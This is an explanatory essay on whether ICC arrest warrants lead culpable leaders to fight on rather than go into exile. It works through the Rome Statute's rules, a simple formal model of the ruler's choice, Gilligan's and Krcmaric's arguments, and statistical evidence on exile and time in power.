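# Whether International Criminal Court Warrants Make Leaders Fight On Rather Than Step Down

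## The Court, its warrants and the choice a leader faces

The International Criminal Court (the Court, or ICC) is a permanent tribunal in The Hague that tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. It works under the Rome Statute, a treaty signed in 1998 that took effect in July 2002. In late November 2026 it had 125 member states, according to Reuters' *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (2026). The United States, Russia, China and Israel are not members. Most of the Court's suspects have been militia commanders and officials, but its judges have also issued arrest warrants for serving leaders: Omar al-Bashir of Sudan in 2009, Muammar Gaddafi of Libya in 2011, Vladimir Putin of Russia in 2023 and Benjamin Netanyahu of Israel in 2024.

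Critics say such warrants can make wars longer. A losing ruler can fight on or leave, and the prospect of imprisonment in The Hague makes leaving worse. The political scientist Daniel Krcmaric argued in *The Price of Justice* (2014), a conference draft, that holding leaders to account takes away the safe exile that once persuaded brutal rulers to go. He later called the problem the justice dilemma, in which the threat of prosecution deters some leaders from committing atrocities but gives those who have already committed them a reason to hold on to power. The strength of the argument depends partly on what the Court can do to a ruler, which is less than many people assume.

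### How a case reaches a sitting leader

Under Article 12 of the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*, the Court usually has jurisdiction only if the alleged crime took place in a member state or the suspect is a citizen of one. A non-member state can also accept the Court's jurisdiction by a declaration. A ruler whose own country never joined can therefore still become a suspect because of what the army does across a border. This is how Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, came to face a warrant over the deportation of Ukrainian children. The rule is narrower for aggression, the crime of starting an unlawful war, because the Court cannot try citizens of a non-member state for it unless the UN Security Council refers the situation.

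Leaving the treaty does not necessarily help a ruler either. The Philippines left in 2019, while the Court was looking at killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's "war on drugs". In April 2026 the appeals judges rejected Duterte's challenge on this point and upheld the Court's jurisdiction, in a judgment discussed in *A Not So Clean Break* (Ochoa, 2026). Philippine police had arrested Duterte in Manila in March 2025. He went on trial on 30 November 2026 and pleaded not guilty (AFP, *Duterte rejects crimes against humanity charges at landmark ICC trial*, 2026).

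An investigation can start when a member state refers a situation to the prosecutor, or when the Security Council does so using its binding powers under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. A Security Council referral can cover countries that never joined the Court, as it did with Sudan and Libya. The prosecutor can also start an investigation without a referral, but only with permission from a panel of judges called the Pre-Trial Chamber. A referral covers a situation, such as the fighting in Darfur since 2002, without naming a suspect, and it may be years before the prosecutor identifies a particular general or president as one.

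The Court must leave a case to a country with jurisdiction that is genuinely investigating or prosecuting it. In March 2026, for example, Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators that supports the Court, recorded that the appeals judges had left the case of Edmond Beina to a special court in the Central African Republic. A ruler rarely benefits from this rule while in power, since few prosecutors investigate their own head of state.

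Next the prosecutor asks the Pre-Trial Chamber for a warrant. The judges must find "reasonable grounds to believe" that the person committed a crime within the Court's jurisdiction. They must also find that an arrest appears necessary, for instance to bring the person to trial or to stop the crimes from continuing. They can keep a warrant secret, as they did with the one for Ronald dela Rosa, Duterte's former police chief, until they unsealed it in May 2026. A warrant stays in force until the Court orders otherwise, even if the person leaves office.

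At the ICC the warrant comes before the charges, so newspapers are using the word loosely when they write, as they often do, that the Court has "indicted" somebody. At some other tribunals the prosecutor files an indictment, a formal list of charges, and a judge confirms it at the outset. ICC judges normally wait until the suspect has arrived before holding a hearing to decide whether there are "substantial grounds" for each charge, a higher standard than the one for the warrant. If they decline to confirm a charge, the warrant lapses for that charge. Conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A ruler under a warrant is therefore a suspect on the lowest of these standards of proof, and may remain one for decades.

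A ruler can avoid conviction by staying out of The Hague. The judges can hold the charges hearing without a suspect who has fled, but Article 63 requires the accused to be present at trial.

Getting a suspect before the Court is the hard part, because it has no police. Its judges depend on governments to make arrests, as Human Rights Watch (2025) noted when it urged Tajikistan to arrest Putin during a visit. Court officials can ask every member state to arrest a suspect, as they did with Putin in 2023, according to the introductory note to the *Finding under Art. 87(7) of the Rome Statute*. Members must then arrest the suspect if he or she enters their territory. If a member refuses, the most the judges can do is declare it in breach and report it to the assembly of member states, or to the Security Council if the Council referred the situation. In spring 2026 the assembly's governing bureau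 invited Italy and Tajikistan to explain why they had let suspects go, and the two countries faced few other consequences.

All this makes a sitting ruler much harder to catch than a former one. Krcmaric argues that a president commands an army and will resist with everything available, since personal survival is at stake. A country that shelters a former president gains little from doing so, and it may not take much pressure to make it stop.

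### Whether office gives any protection

Under customary international law, a serving head of state has personal immunity from the courts of other countries. This immunity covers all acts, including crimes, and ends when the person leaves office. But under Article 27 of the Rome Statute, official capacity "shall in no case exempt a person from criminal responsibility", and immunities do not stop the Court from exercising jurisdiction. This is uncontroversial among member states because they agreed to it when they joined.

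The dispute is about leaders of states that have not joined the Court. Mongolia, a member, received Putin in September 2024 and argued that it had to respect his immunity as president, which Russia had never given up. Tajikistan made the same argument after Putin's visit in October 2025, and also cited a 2008 regional agreement on the security of visiting heads of state. It could also point to Article 98, under which the Court may not ask a member to break its duties to a third state on immunity. In Mongolia's case, the American Society of International Law (ASIL) reports, the judges said they were asking a member to do what it had promised, not ruling on whether Russia was bound by the treaty. ZMINA's *International Criminal Court declares Tajikistan’s failure to execute arrest warrant for Putin* (2026) summarises a similar answer to Tajikistan, in which the judges held that a country that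 joins accepts Article 27 and that side agreements to protect officials do not release it.

Many lawyers think this reasoning skips a step. They argue that a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that never signed it, and that a foreign president's immunity is a right of that president's state. This objection was easier to answer in Bashir's case, because the Security Council had ordered Sudan to cooperate and Sudan, as a UN member, had to obey. The judges could read that order as lifting Bashir's immunity. No such order exists for Russia, which would veto one. The Court's position is still settled for now. Maia (2026), in *Can Peace Negotiations Justify Non-Execution of ICC Arrest Warrants?*, notes that the judges repeated it in June 2026, in a ruling on a possible visit by Putin for peace talks.

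In June 2025 Ukraine and the Council of Europe agreed to set up a special tribunal for the crime of aggression against Ukraine. Unlike the ICC's rules, the tribunal's rules preserve personal immunity, according to Uribe Bustamante's *Rethinking Personal Immunities before International Courts* (2026). The judge must suspend proceedings against a president, prime minister or foreign minister until that person leaves office or the state waives the immunity. This design is legally more cautious, but the incentive it creates looks worse, at least if the critics are right about how rulers think, because the case can resume as soon as the leader steps down.

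### Pausing a case

The treaty contains one clear way for a body outside the Court to pause a prosecution that gets in the way of peace. Under Article 16, the Security Council can pass a resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter asking the Court to suspend an investigation or prosecution for twelve months, and it can renew the request. Such a resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. Maia records the judges' view that nothing else in the treaty suspends a member's duty to arrest. Nazhat Shameem Khan, the Court's deputy prosecutor, told AP that peace talks cannot halt the Ukraine case but the Security Council could defer it.

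The prosecutor has a separate power, under Article 53, to decline to investigate or charge "in the interests of justice". De Souza Dias and Akande, in *When Should the ICC Prosecutor Defer Investigations or Prosecutions*, argue that peace negotiations should count among those interests. The prosecutor's office interpreted the phrase more narrowly in its 2007 and 2013 policy papers, which left peace to other institutions. Even under the broader interpretation, judges would have to review a decision not to proceed, and the prosecutor could reconsider it whenever new facts emerged.

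Suppose a sixty-year-old ruler is offered exile and a one-year deferral of prosecution. Staying protected until eighty would take nineteen renewals, and any permanent member of the Security Council could veto any of them. A promise from the prosecutor is no firmer. Diplomats who want to trade immunity for peace therefore have very little they can credibly offer, which is a large part of why the critics worry.

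Krcmaric adds that the problem begins before a warrant is issued. A leader who has presided over mass killing (a "culpable leader" in this research) can expect that some court may open a case after he hands over power, whatever anyone said beforehand. So a culpable leader without a warrant may also distrust an offer of exile, and withholding warrants during peace talks might help less than it seems to.

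### The choice in numbers

It helps to write the ruler's problem down. Let V be the value to the ruler of winning and staying in power, and D the value of losing, which may mean death at the hands of rebels. Let E be the value of a safe exile and J the value of a cell in The Hague. The chance of winning is p. The chance that the host state, the country that shelters the ruler, later hands the ruler over is q. The ruler fights on if

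pV + (1 − p)D > (1 − q)E + qJ

The left side is the average value of fighting. The right side is the value of leaving, which means a good life abroad if the host keeps its word and prison if it does not.

Suppose victory is worth V = 100 to a ruler, defeat D = 0, safe exile E = 60 and prison J = 10. These figures are invented and only their order matters. Prison ranks above defeat because the Court has no death penalty, while a rebel militia might kill the ruler without a trial. Let q be the chance that the host country hands the ruler over. If q is 0, leaving is worth 60, so the ruler fights only with a better than 60 percent chance of winning. If q is 80 percent, leaving is worth 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 10 = 20, and the ruler fights with any chance above 20 percent. In general the threshold is 0.6 − 0.5q, so each ten-point rise in the risk of a handover lowers it by five points.

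Rulers with a 70 percent chance of victory fight whether or not exile is safe, and those with a 10 percent chance leave either way. Only rulers whose chances lie between 20 and 60 percent fight because exile is unsafe. In real cases, then, it is not enough to show that a wanted leader fought on. One also has to ask whether the same leader, with the same army, would have left if exile had been safe.

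The formula also shows where the critics' argument could fail. If the ruler's own successors are likely to take revenge wherever the ruler goes, safe exile may be worth no more than prison. Set E at 10 and the value of leaving is 10 for every value of q, so the Court changes nothing. (The political scientist Alyssa Prorok later found something of this kind in civil wars, where the Court's involvement prolonged fighting less when leaders already faced a high risk of punishment at home.)

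A warrant might also lower p, the leader's chance of winning. Allies may drift away from a wanted leader, and commanders may start thinking about their own futures. Just Security's *Pursuing Truth, Not Peace* accepts that this can happen in special circumstances, where a court has enough influence over a leader's forces or allies that charges make it impossible to go on leading. Suppose a ruler has a safe place to go but chooses to fight because he has a 65 percent chance of winning. If a warrant raises q to 0.8 but also cuts his chance of winning to 15 percent, fighting is now worth 15 and leaving 20, so he leaves. Critics tend to look only at the right side of the inequality, where a warrant always makes leaving less attractive. Whether p falls by enough to matter depends on the particular army and allies, and the Just Security article, which is sceptical that courts can end wars, predicts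 that such cases will be rare.

If no country will take the ruler in, the only choices are to fight or to surrender to the Court. With a 5 percent chance of winning, fighting is worth 5 and surrender is worth 10, so a ruler with odds this poor would surrender.

### Gambling for resurrection

"Gambling for resurrection" means taking a bet that is bad on average but attractive to somebody with little left to lose. The standard comparison is with the manager of a failing bank, who may as well put the remaining deposits on a long shot. A win saves the bank and the manager's job, while a loss falls mostly on the depositors.

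George Downs and David Rocke applied the idea to war in a 1994 article. They treated a leader as an agent whom the public employs to decide about war but cannot watch closely. The public's main punishment is to remove the leader. Once a war has gone badly enough that removal is likely, that threat no longer deters the leader. Fighting on then adds almost no personal risk and keeps alive a small chance of a victory that would make up for the earlier failure, even though the public might much prefer a settlement.

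With the numbers above, an offensive with a 15 percent chance of winning the war and an 85 percent chance of ruin is worth 15 to the ruler. A ruler who can retire safely, which is worth 60, turns it down. If the host is certain to hand the ruler over, retirement is worth only 10, and the ruler orders the offensive. The inequality leaves out the soldiers and civilians who will die as a result, so a choice that makes sense for the ruler can be dreadful for everyone else.

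In *War and Punishment* (2000), Hein Goemans shifted attention from losing office to what happens to leaders afterwards. Goemans argued that leaders care a great deal about whether they will end up living in comfort, in prison or dead, and that this depends on the kind of regime they run. Democratic leaders who settle on poor terms may lose an election but can expect to live in peace. Highly repressive dictators can often survive a modest defeat by crushing dissent. Leaders of regimes in the middle, which exclude much of the population from power but cannot fully repress it, face severe domestic punishment after a small loss as well as after a catastrophic one. They therefore have reason to fight on for a victory large enough to buy off their opponents. Goemans's main example was Germany in the First World War, whose leaders raised their war aims as their prospects got worse.

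Goemans and two colleagues also built Archigos, a dataset of who actually ruled each country and what happened to them after they left power. Much of the statistical work on the justice dilemma depends on it. The older research dealt with how punishment at home affects wars between states, whereas Krcmaric asks how punishment abroad affects civil wars. The mechanism is the same, but rulers who feared punishment at home could escape it by going into exile. Such a ruler has good reason to distrust a new government's promise of amnesty, since that government can break the promise once it controls the army. Exile meant he didn't have to trust the rebels. Idi Amin, under whom several hundred thousand Ugandans died, fled when his enemies marched on Kampala in 1979 and lived comfortably in Saudi Arabia until his death.

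### The pessimists and Gilligan

People have worried that courts prolong wars for about as long as the Court has existed. In 2003 Jack Snyder and Leslie Vinjamuri argued that trials pursued without regard to political conditions could do more harm than good. They were concerned about "spoilers", armed leaders who can wreck a peace process and whose cooperation negotiators may have to secure with an amnesty. The same year, Jack Goldsmith and Stephen Krasner objected to international prosecutions that ignore power and political consequences, and Krcmaric counts them among the first to ask how tribunals alter leaders' incentives.

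The early pessimists had a plausible argument but little evidence. Kathryn Sikkink and Carrie Booth Walling complained in 2007 that there were many claims about the damage trials do and little solid evidence for them. Krcmaric, who shares the pessimists' conclusion, concedes much of this. Most of the early work judged whether a tribunal had helped in one or two conflicts, which cannot show what would have happened without the tribunal.

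Simmons et al. (2009), in *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court*, asked why a government with a record of violence would join a court that might prosecute its own leaders. They argued that a government that has given up its own impunity can more believably promise its opponents that it will hold back, which may help both sides towards talks. On this view, giving up a safe exit has some value for peace, provided the leader does so before the atrocities.

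Michael Gilligan's *Is Enforcement Necessary for Effectiveness?* (2006) is the most direct reply to the pessimists. It builds a formal model of a leader who may be deposed and a foreign state that can offer the leader asylum, then adds a court with no power to arrest anyone. Gilligan concludes that the court does not make leaders stay in power longer, that some leaders still end up before it, and that it may deter a few atrocities at the margin.

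With the numbers already in use, any ruler with less than a 60 percent chance of winning accepts asylum before the Court exists. Once it exists, a ruler whose chance is under 10 percent would surrender if nobody offered asylum, because prison is worth 10 and fighting is worth less. The foreign state knows this and has no reason to make an offer, so the ruler loses power as before but goes to prison instead of into asylum. A ruler whose chance is between 10 and 60 percent would rather fight than surrender, so the foreign state still offers asylum and the ruler accepts. Above 60 percent, the ruler fights with or without the Court. The Court therefore does not prolong any reign, and because some brutal rulers now go to prison, it makes atrocities slightly less attractive from the start. *Fuzzy Logic* (2008), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, identified the leaders who would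 surrender as the core of the argument.

The table compares this with two cases that are worse for the leader. In one, the host has an 80 percent chance of giving way, and in the other, nobody offers shelter.

| Ruler's chance of winning | No Court, safe exile | Court, safe exile on offer when needed | Court, host likely to give way | Court, no host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | exile | surrender | exile | surrender |
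| 15% | exile | exile | exile | fight |
| 30% | exile | exile | fight | fight |
| 50% | exile | exile | fight | fight |
| 70% | fight | fight | fight | fight |

The third column shows Gilligan's result, and the fourth and fifth show what the pessimists fear. They differ because Gilligan's model, as Krcmaric points out, assumes that a foreign state loses nothing by sheltering a wanted ruler, so asylum remains available and safe whenever it is needed to end a reign. Krcmaric accepts that this assumption is reasonable for the Court alone, since it cannot force a state to hand over a ruler. But other governments can pressure the host by cutting aid, refusing meetings and embarrassing it in public, and once sheltering a ruler has these consequences, q rises.

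Krcmaric relies on the case of Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, who gave up power in 2003 in return for exile in Nigeria. President Olusegun Obasanjo said publicly that Nigeria would not surrender him to an international court. Human rights groups and Western governments, including some that had helped arrange the deal, pressed for a handover, and George W. Bush refused to meet Obasanjo until Nigeria acted. Nigeria gave way in 2006, and the Special Court for Sierra Leone, a separate tribunal from the ICC, later sentenced Taylor to fifty years in prison. This is one case, and a host with stronger reasons to resist Washington might have held out. Still, other rulers could see from it that a host may come under pressure to hand over a wanted leader.

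Krcmaric's second objection is that no head of state had ever voluntarily surrendered to an international criminal tribunal by the time the draft appeared in 2014. This is weaker evidence against Gilligan's model than it might seem, because rulers in the model surrender only when they are nearly certain to lose and have nowhere to go, and such moments may be so brief that the rebels reach them first. The lack of surrenders does suggest that rulers would seldom surrender in the way the model describes.

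Neither side's assumption can hold for every host country. A member state has a legal duty to arrest anyone the Court wants, and it may also depend on Western aid. Saudi Arabia, which took in Idi Amin, and Russia are not members. A ruler who can choose will look for a host that is willing to offer shelter and able to resist outside pressure. The pessimists' argument depends on such hosts being scarce.

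## Do leaders accused of atrocities still go into exile?

If safe hosts have become scarce, fewer rulers responsible for mass killings should be going into exile. Such rulers used to do so regularly, as Idi Amin did. In 1986 Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines moved to Hawaii and Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti to the French Riviera. *The Justice Dilemma* (Krcmaric 2020) contrasts them with more recent rulers like Muammar Gaddafi, who stayed in Libya and died there.

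Krcmaric also counted how often leaders went into exile, since a few well-chosen cases can fit almost any theory. He published his results in an article, *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2018), and then in the book. In *Where Do Ousted Dictators Go?*, Escriba-Folch and Krcmaric (2017) report that the share of ousted dictators who went into exile had fallen below 10 percent by 2012. They add that leaders without mass killings on their record still went into exile at the old rate, so the drop came from those with such killings on their record.

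### How the study counts leaders

Each row in the data covers one leader in one year. A ruler in power from 1970 to 1979 has ten rows, and a country that changed rulers in June has two rows for that year. The leaders' names and later fates come from Archigos, which lists whoever holds effective power, such as a prime minister rather than a figurehead king. The version available to Krcmaric stopped at 2004, so he extended it to 2010 using news reports and the Archigos rules. The outcome he wanted to explain was whether the leader went into exile that year.

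To decide which leaders were culpable, Krcmaric used Jay Ulfelder and Benjamin Valentino's list of mass killings. The list covers episodes in which state agents intentionally killed at least 1,000 noncombatants from a particular group during a period of sustained violence. A leader counts as culpable from the year the killing starts until leaving office. Ahmed Sékou Touré, for example, ruled Guinea from 1958 to 1984. The killing there lasted from 1960 to 1980, so he counts as culpable from 1960 to 1984. Krcmaric preferred this list to a list of genocides because the legal definition of genocide leaves out political victims and requires a judgment about what the killers intended.

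He then fitted a logistic regression, the standard tool for yes-or-no outcomes. If P is the chance that a leader goes into exile in a given year, the model is

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × culpable + c₁ × conflict + c₂ × revolts + c₃ × West + c₄ × democracy

The key number is b, which is negative if culpable leaders flee less often than other leaders in similar trouble. The remaining terms are meant to control for differences in the leaders' circumstances. "Conflict" has three levels, for years with fewer than 25 battle deaths, 25 to 999, and 1,000 or more. "Revolts" counts attempts to change the rulers by irregular means, since mass protests can drive out a leader without a war. "West" measures how closely the country's votes in the UN General Assembly match those of the United States and its allies, because leaders friendly to the West may have less to fear from prosecutors.

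Krcmaric fitted the model once for the years before 1998 and again for the years from 1998 on. In the earlier period b was close to zero, and culpable and nonculpable leaders went into exile at what Krcmaric calls "virtually identical rates". In the later period culpable leaders were about six times less likely to go. (The published abstract of the book's chapter on exile, *The Mechanism*, has culpable leaders fleeing more often than others in the earlier period. The book's opening chapter reports no effect, so the abstract may simply be loose.)

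### Why 1998

Krcmaric picks 1998 as the turning point because of two events. In July, governments signed the Rome Statute, which created a permanent international criminal court. In October, British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, on a Spanish judge's warrant for crimes committed in Chile. No country had previously arrested a foreign former leader for international crimes. Krcmaric's 2015 dissertation had treated the arrest alone as the turning point. That position is easier to defend because the Statute did not take effect until 2002 and gave the Court no means of catching anybody, whereas rulers could see immediately from the arrest that a trip to London might end in custody.

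Still, the lesson of the Pinochet case was mixed. Pinochet lived in Chile and had come to London for back surgery, so this was not a case of a host giving up an exile. Britain's highest court ruled that immunity did not protect him from extradition for torture, but in March 2000 the home secretary judged him too ill for trial and let him fly home. No foreign court ever tried him. A cautious dictator might have concluded that it was dangerous to travel but safe to stay with a loyal host. Mengistu Haile Mariam, the former dictator of Ethiopia, seems to have thought much the same. Human Rights Watch (2003) described him as living in Zimbabwe and afraid to travel abroad.

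To avoid choosing the date by hand, Krcmaric also ran a test that finds the sharpest break in a series. He applied it to the share of the world's culpable leaders who went into exile each year. The sharpest break came in 1997, the year before Pinochet's arrest. This is decent evidence that something changed in the late 1990s, but the test cannot separate the effect of Pinochet's arrest from that of the Rome Statute, or either from that of the UN tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda, which were by then putting people on trial.

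### What the sixfold gap rests on

The later figure depends on very few leaders. The abstract of the exile chapter describes Charles Taylor, whom Nigeria handed over in 2006, as one of the few culpable leaders to go into exile after 1998. Suppose, to take invented figures, that two culpable leaders fled in a period when twelve would have fled at the nonculpable rate. That sixfold gap would be hard to attribute to chance, but one more exile would make it fourfold and one fewer would make it twelvefold. The finding that culpable leaders were less likely than others to flee is therefore more reliable than the estimate of a sixfold gap.

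Deciding who counts as an exile also takes judgment. In *The Post-Exile Fate of Leaders*, Kubota, Hidaka and Yukawa (2022) reviewed the Archigos cases from 1970 to 2014 one by one. They started with 85 irregular departures that Archigos had marked as exile, dropped three and added nine, ending with 91. One of the three was Mohammad Najibullah of Afghanistan, who they judged had not really gone into exile. Revisions on this scale would hardly matter for the earlier period, which had many exiles, but in the later period two or three revisions among the culpable leaders could halve or double the gap.

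Another difficulty is that the outcome, a leader's chance of going into exile in a given year, is the chance of losing power multiplied by the chance of fleeing once power is lost. Suppose 6 percent of nonculpable leaders fall each year and a fifth of those flee, for an exile rate of 1.2 percent. If only 1 percent of culpable leaders fall and a fifth of those flee, their rate is 0.2 percent. The gap is sixfold, even though fallen leaders in both groups flee equally often. The controls for conflict and revolts reduce this problem but don't remove it, because two rulers who face equally large revolts may have very different armies. Krcmaric could reply that culpable leaders fall less often because they have nowhere to go and so cling to power. That may be so, but the exile figures would look the same if mass killers after 1998 were simply better entrenched.

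One possible explanation for why culpable leaders would be better entrenched after 1998 but not before is the end of the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow lost interest in propping up clients and, perhaps, in sheltering them. Krcmaric checked this by shortening the earlier period to 1989–1997, so that both periods fall after the Cold War. Exile rates for culpable and nonculpable leaders still did not differ significantly before 1998. This answers the simplest version of the objection, but those nine years contain few exiles, so the test could have missed a real difference.

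That check does not rule out a subtler version of this explanation. Dictators who had depended on a superpower were falling in the nine years before Pinochet's arrest in 1998. Mengistu fled in 1991, after Soviet aid ended, and Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire fled in 1997. The mass killers still in power in 1998, among them Gaddafi and Saddam Hussein, had survived this period and had oil and loyal security forces. Exile among culpable leaders would then have dropped in the late 1990s even without Pinochet's arrest. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. A comparison limited to leaders who lost power would help.

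Krcmaric also tested whether leaders who commit atrocities in an age of prosecutions differ from other leaders in ways that affect exile. Someone who orders a massacre knowing what happened to Pinochet may be unusually willing to take risks, and so would fight on whatever the courts did. Krcmaric therefore estimated two equations together, one predicting which leaders preside over mass killing, from ethnic polarisation, conflict, openness to trade and democracy, and the other predicting exile. If a hidden trait such as a taste for risk drives both, leaders who kill when the first equation predicts they won't will also tend to stay when the second predicts they will leave, so the errors in the two equations will be correlated. He found no significant correlation, and the gap in exile remained.

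That is only partly reassuring. With so few exiles, the method would miss a moderate correlation. It also needs at least one factor that affects killing without affecting exile, and openness to trade is a doubtful candidate, since a ruler with foreign business partners may also have foreign friends willing to take him in. Krcmaric also argues in the same book that the threat of prosecution deters many leaders from mass killing. If he is right, the leaders who kill anyway must differ as a group from the mass killers of the 1970s, and that difference should explain part of the gap.

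### Culpability is not a warrant

Even if the result is correct, it concerns leaders who had presided over mass killing, and hardly any of them were under a warrant. Between 1998 and 2010, the ICC issued a public warrant for only one sitting head of state, Omar al-Bashir. The study compares culpable leaders in two eras, not leaders with and without warrants, so it cannot show how much a warrant further reduces a leader's chance of going into exile.

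It also cannot show whether the ICC in particular was responsible. Krcmaric lists several former leaders who ended up before international courts after 1998, and only one of them, Laurent Gbagbo of Ivory Coast, went to the ICC. A UN tribunal tried Slobodan Milošević, a court in Cambodia tried the former Khmer Rouge head of state Khieu Samphan, and a special court in Senegal convicted Hissène Habré, the former dictator of Chad. Habré's case gives a ruler considering exile the most reason to worry, because he had lived in Dakar since 1990, well before the supposed turning point of 1998, and Senegal still put him on trial 25 years later.

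This breadth gives critics of the Court some support, since it fits Krcmaric's view that culpable leaders distrust exile even without a warrant. But it also means that abolishing the ICC might restore very little of those leaders' old confidence in exile.

### Checks by other researchers

No one appears to have published a direct replication of the study. Reviews have been favorable. In *Consequences of the Threat of Prosecution* (2021), Joyce Leader, a retired American diplomat who served in Rwanda before the genocide, called the book's analysis rigorous and asked for conflict-prevention policies to accompany the prosecutions. She accepted the statistics without testing them.

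The most direct challenge to the idea that the worst offenders have stopped going into exile comes from Kubota and colleagues' data on 91 exiled leaders. They scored each leader's human rights abuses by averaging the country's yearly ratings during the leader's tenure on the Political Terror Scale, which runs from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. If the worst offenders had stopped going abroad, the exiles of the 2000s should have milder scores than those of the 1970s and 1980s. Kubota and colleagues saw no sign of this in their plot.

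The plot is a weaker test than Krcmaric's. It includes only leaders who left, so it cannot show how many comparable leaders stayed. The scale also covers torture, political imprisonment and everyday terror, so a ruler can score badly without coming near 1,000 dead. But international crimes include torture and persecution, and a ruler who ran a police state has some reason to fear a court. If fear of prosecution were keeping abusive leaders from going into exile, the scores would probably show at least a slight effect.

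Of the 91 exiled leaders in the same data, 58 percent eventually went home, and more than half of those who returned held public office again. João Bernardo "Nino" Vieira of Guinea-Bissau fled to Portugal in 1999 after losing a civil war, went home under an amnesty in 2005 and won that year's presidential election. Soldiers murdered him four years later. Only two of the 91 were assassinated while abroad, but about a third faced prosecution at home, and about a third had to change host countries. Hidaka, Kubota and Yukawa (2025), in *Life after exile*, conclude from the finished dataset that most exiled leaders return and resume power. So a ruler considering safe exile is often also considering a chance to return to power, and the threat of arrest puts both at risk.

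Kim (2024), in the working paper *The Narrowing Path*, followed 452 rebel leaders and found that 91 had gone into exile (coincidentally the same number as above). Courts could push rebels toward exile rather than away from it, because they make it harder for governments to grant the amnesties they could once offer. Kim finds that rebels responsible for serious crimes are more likely to flee abroad when their home country has bound itself more tightly to international criminal law or has had more attention from the ICC. These rebels also choose hosts where the risk of prosecution is lower, a preference that rebels without such crimes don't show. The paper doesn't test whether presidents stay in office, but it suggests that people with a reason to fear arrest pay attention to where they might be arrested, which Krcmaric's argument requires. Most of the exiled rebels, however, had not retired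 and were still commanding their groups from abroad.

### Leaders who fled after the data end

Krcmaric's figures stop at 2010. The table lists some prominent leaders who have fled since then, with the two facts about each that matter for the argument.

| Leader | Left office | Host | Host a member of the Court? | State killing of 1,000 or more under this leader? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blaise Compaoré, Burkina Faso | 2014 | Ivory Coast | yes | no |
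| Viktor Yanukovych, Ukraine | 2014 | Russia | no | no |
| Yahya Jammeh, Gambia | 2017 | Equatorial Guinea | no | no |
| Evo Morales, Bolivia | 2019 | Mexico, then Argentina | yes | no |
| Gotabaya Rajapaksa, Sri Lanka | 2022 | Singapore, then Thailand | no | no, as the coding works |
| Sheikh Hasina, Bangladesh | 2024 | India | no | probably |

Compaoré and Morales are the book's examples of leaders who were unpopular but not mass killers, and both settled in member states without trouble from the Court. Yanukovych's flight counts in the theory's favour because the book codes him as nonculpable. About a hundred protesters died in Kyiv in the winter of 2013–14, far below the threshold. Ukraine's new government accepted the Court's jurisdiction over those months, and in 2015 the prosecutor's office provisionally concluded that the violence had not amounted to crimes against humanity. Even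 so, he went to Russia, which was never going to hand him over. Good Authority's *Is exile a dead end* (2026) notes that he is still there, and that Askar Akayev, whom protesters drove out of Kyrgyzstan in 2005, lived in Russia for 16 years.

The threshold fits poorly with what courts prosecute. A truth commission in Gambia held Jammeh's government responsible for some 240 deaths, and a prosecutor could well call killings on that scale crimes against humanity. The coding also treats Gotabaya Rajapaksa as nonculpable. He ran Sri Lanka's defence ministry in 2009, when the army's last offensive against the Tamil Tigers killed many thousands of civilians, but his brother Mahinda was president, so the coding attributes those deaths to Mahinda. When protesters drove Gotabaya out in July 2022, he passed through the Maldives, Singapore and Thailand, and went home after seven weeks. The coding implies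 that he could go anywhere, but human rights lawyers asked Singapore to arrest him.

Hasina is the hard case. Her security forces shot at protesters for three weeks in the summer of 2024, and the UN human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people may have died, most of them killed by those forces. That would probably make her culpable under the rule, and she fled to India on 5 August. Bashar al-Assad flew to Moscow that December, which would make two culpable leaders who went into exile within half a year. The dataset has only a few such people since 1998, so adding two would noticeably shrink the sixfold gap.

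Neither India nor Russia has joined the Court, and neither is easy to pressure. Bangladesh asked India to return Hasina, and in November 2025 a domestic tribunal in Dhaka sentenced her to death in her absence. India had not handed her over by then. It seems that culpable leaders can still flee if a powerful state outside the treaty supports them. But the choice of host may have little to do with the treaty. Earlier work by Escribà-Folch and Krcmaric, cited by Kubota and colleagues, found that exiled rulers tend to go to nearby countries and to ones with ties such as an alliance or a colonial past. India surrounds Bangladesh on three sides and had backed Hasina for years, so she might have gone there even if the Court had never existed.

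Her flight also came very late. By the morning she left, crowds were marching on her residence and the army's commanders had decided not to fire on them. In the worked example from the previous section, a ruler with a 5 percent chance of winning leaves even if there is an 80 percent chance that the host gives way, so critics of prosecution would also expect a last-minute escape. Their argument is about rulers who still have perhaps a 30 or 40 percent chance of winning and might have left earlier, which in her case would have meant July.

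## Do prosecutions keep dictators in power longer?

A drop in exile does not necessarily mean that dictators stay in power longer. A ruler who won't flee may still fall to a coup, lose an election or retire at home under an amnesty. To find out whether the threat of trial keeps rulers in power longer, political scientists have to measure time in power, and they have not all measured it the same way.

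A leader's fall, the end of a regime and a transition to democracy are different outcomes, and people can easily quote a study of one as though it were about another. In 2017 Zimbabwe's army forced out Robert Mugabe, but his party kept control. Rebels drove Mobutu Sese Seko out of Zaire in 1997 and ended his regime, but another dictatorship followed. In Tunisia in 2011 the ruler and the regime fell together, and a democracy followed for about a decade.

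### Trials in neighbouring countries

In *Human Rights Prosecutions and Autocratic Survival* (2015), Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright studied whether dictatorships became democracies when neighbouring countries were trying officials for human rights abuses. Their list of trials, compiled by Hunjoon Kim and Kathryn Sikkink, covers countries in transition to democracy, so a dictator next door could see what a successor might do. They report that personalist dictatorships, in which power rests with one ruler rather than with a party, army or royal family, are less likely to democratise when their neighbours prosecute. Neighbours' trials did not deter transitions in other dictatorships.

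The difference depends on what the old elite keeps afterwards. A ruling party that loses an election still has seats, money and lawyers, and it can return to power, as the Kuomintang did in Taiwan and the PRI did in Mexico. Generals keep control of soldiers and weapons. Augusto Pinochet commanded Chile's army for eight years after leaving the presidency, and few civilian politicians wanted to test how the army would react if they put him on trial. Personalist rulers tend to have neither protection, partly because they weakened the party and the army to prevent rivals from emerging. When such a ruler leaves, nobody with power has a reason to keep the new government's promises to him.

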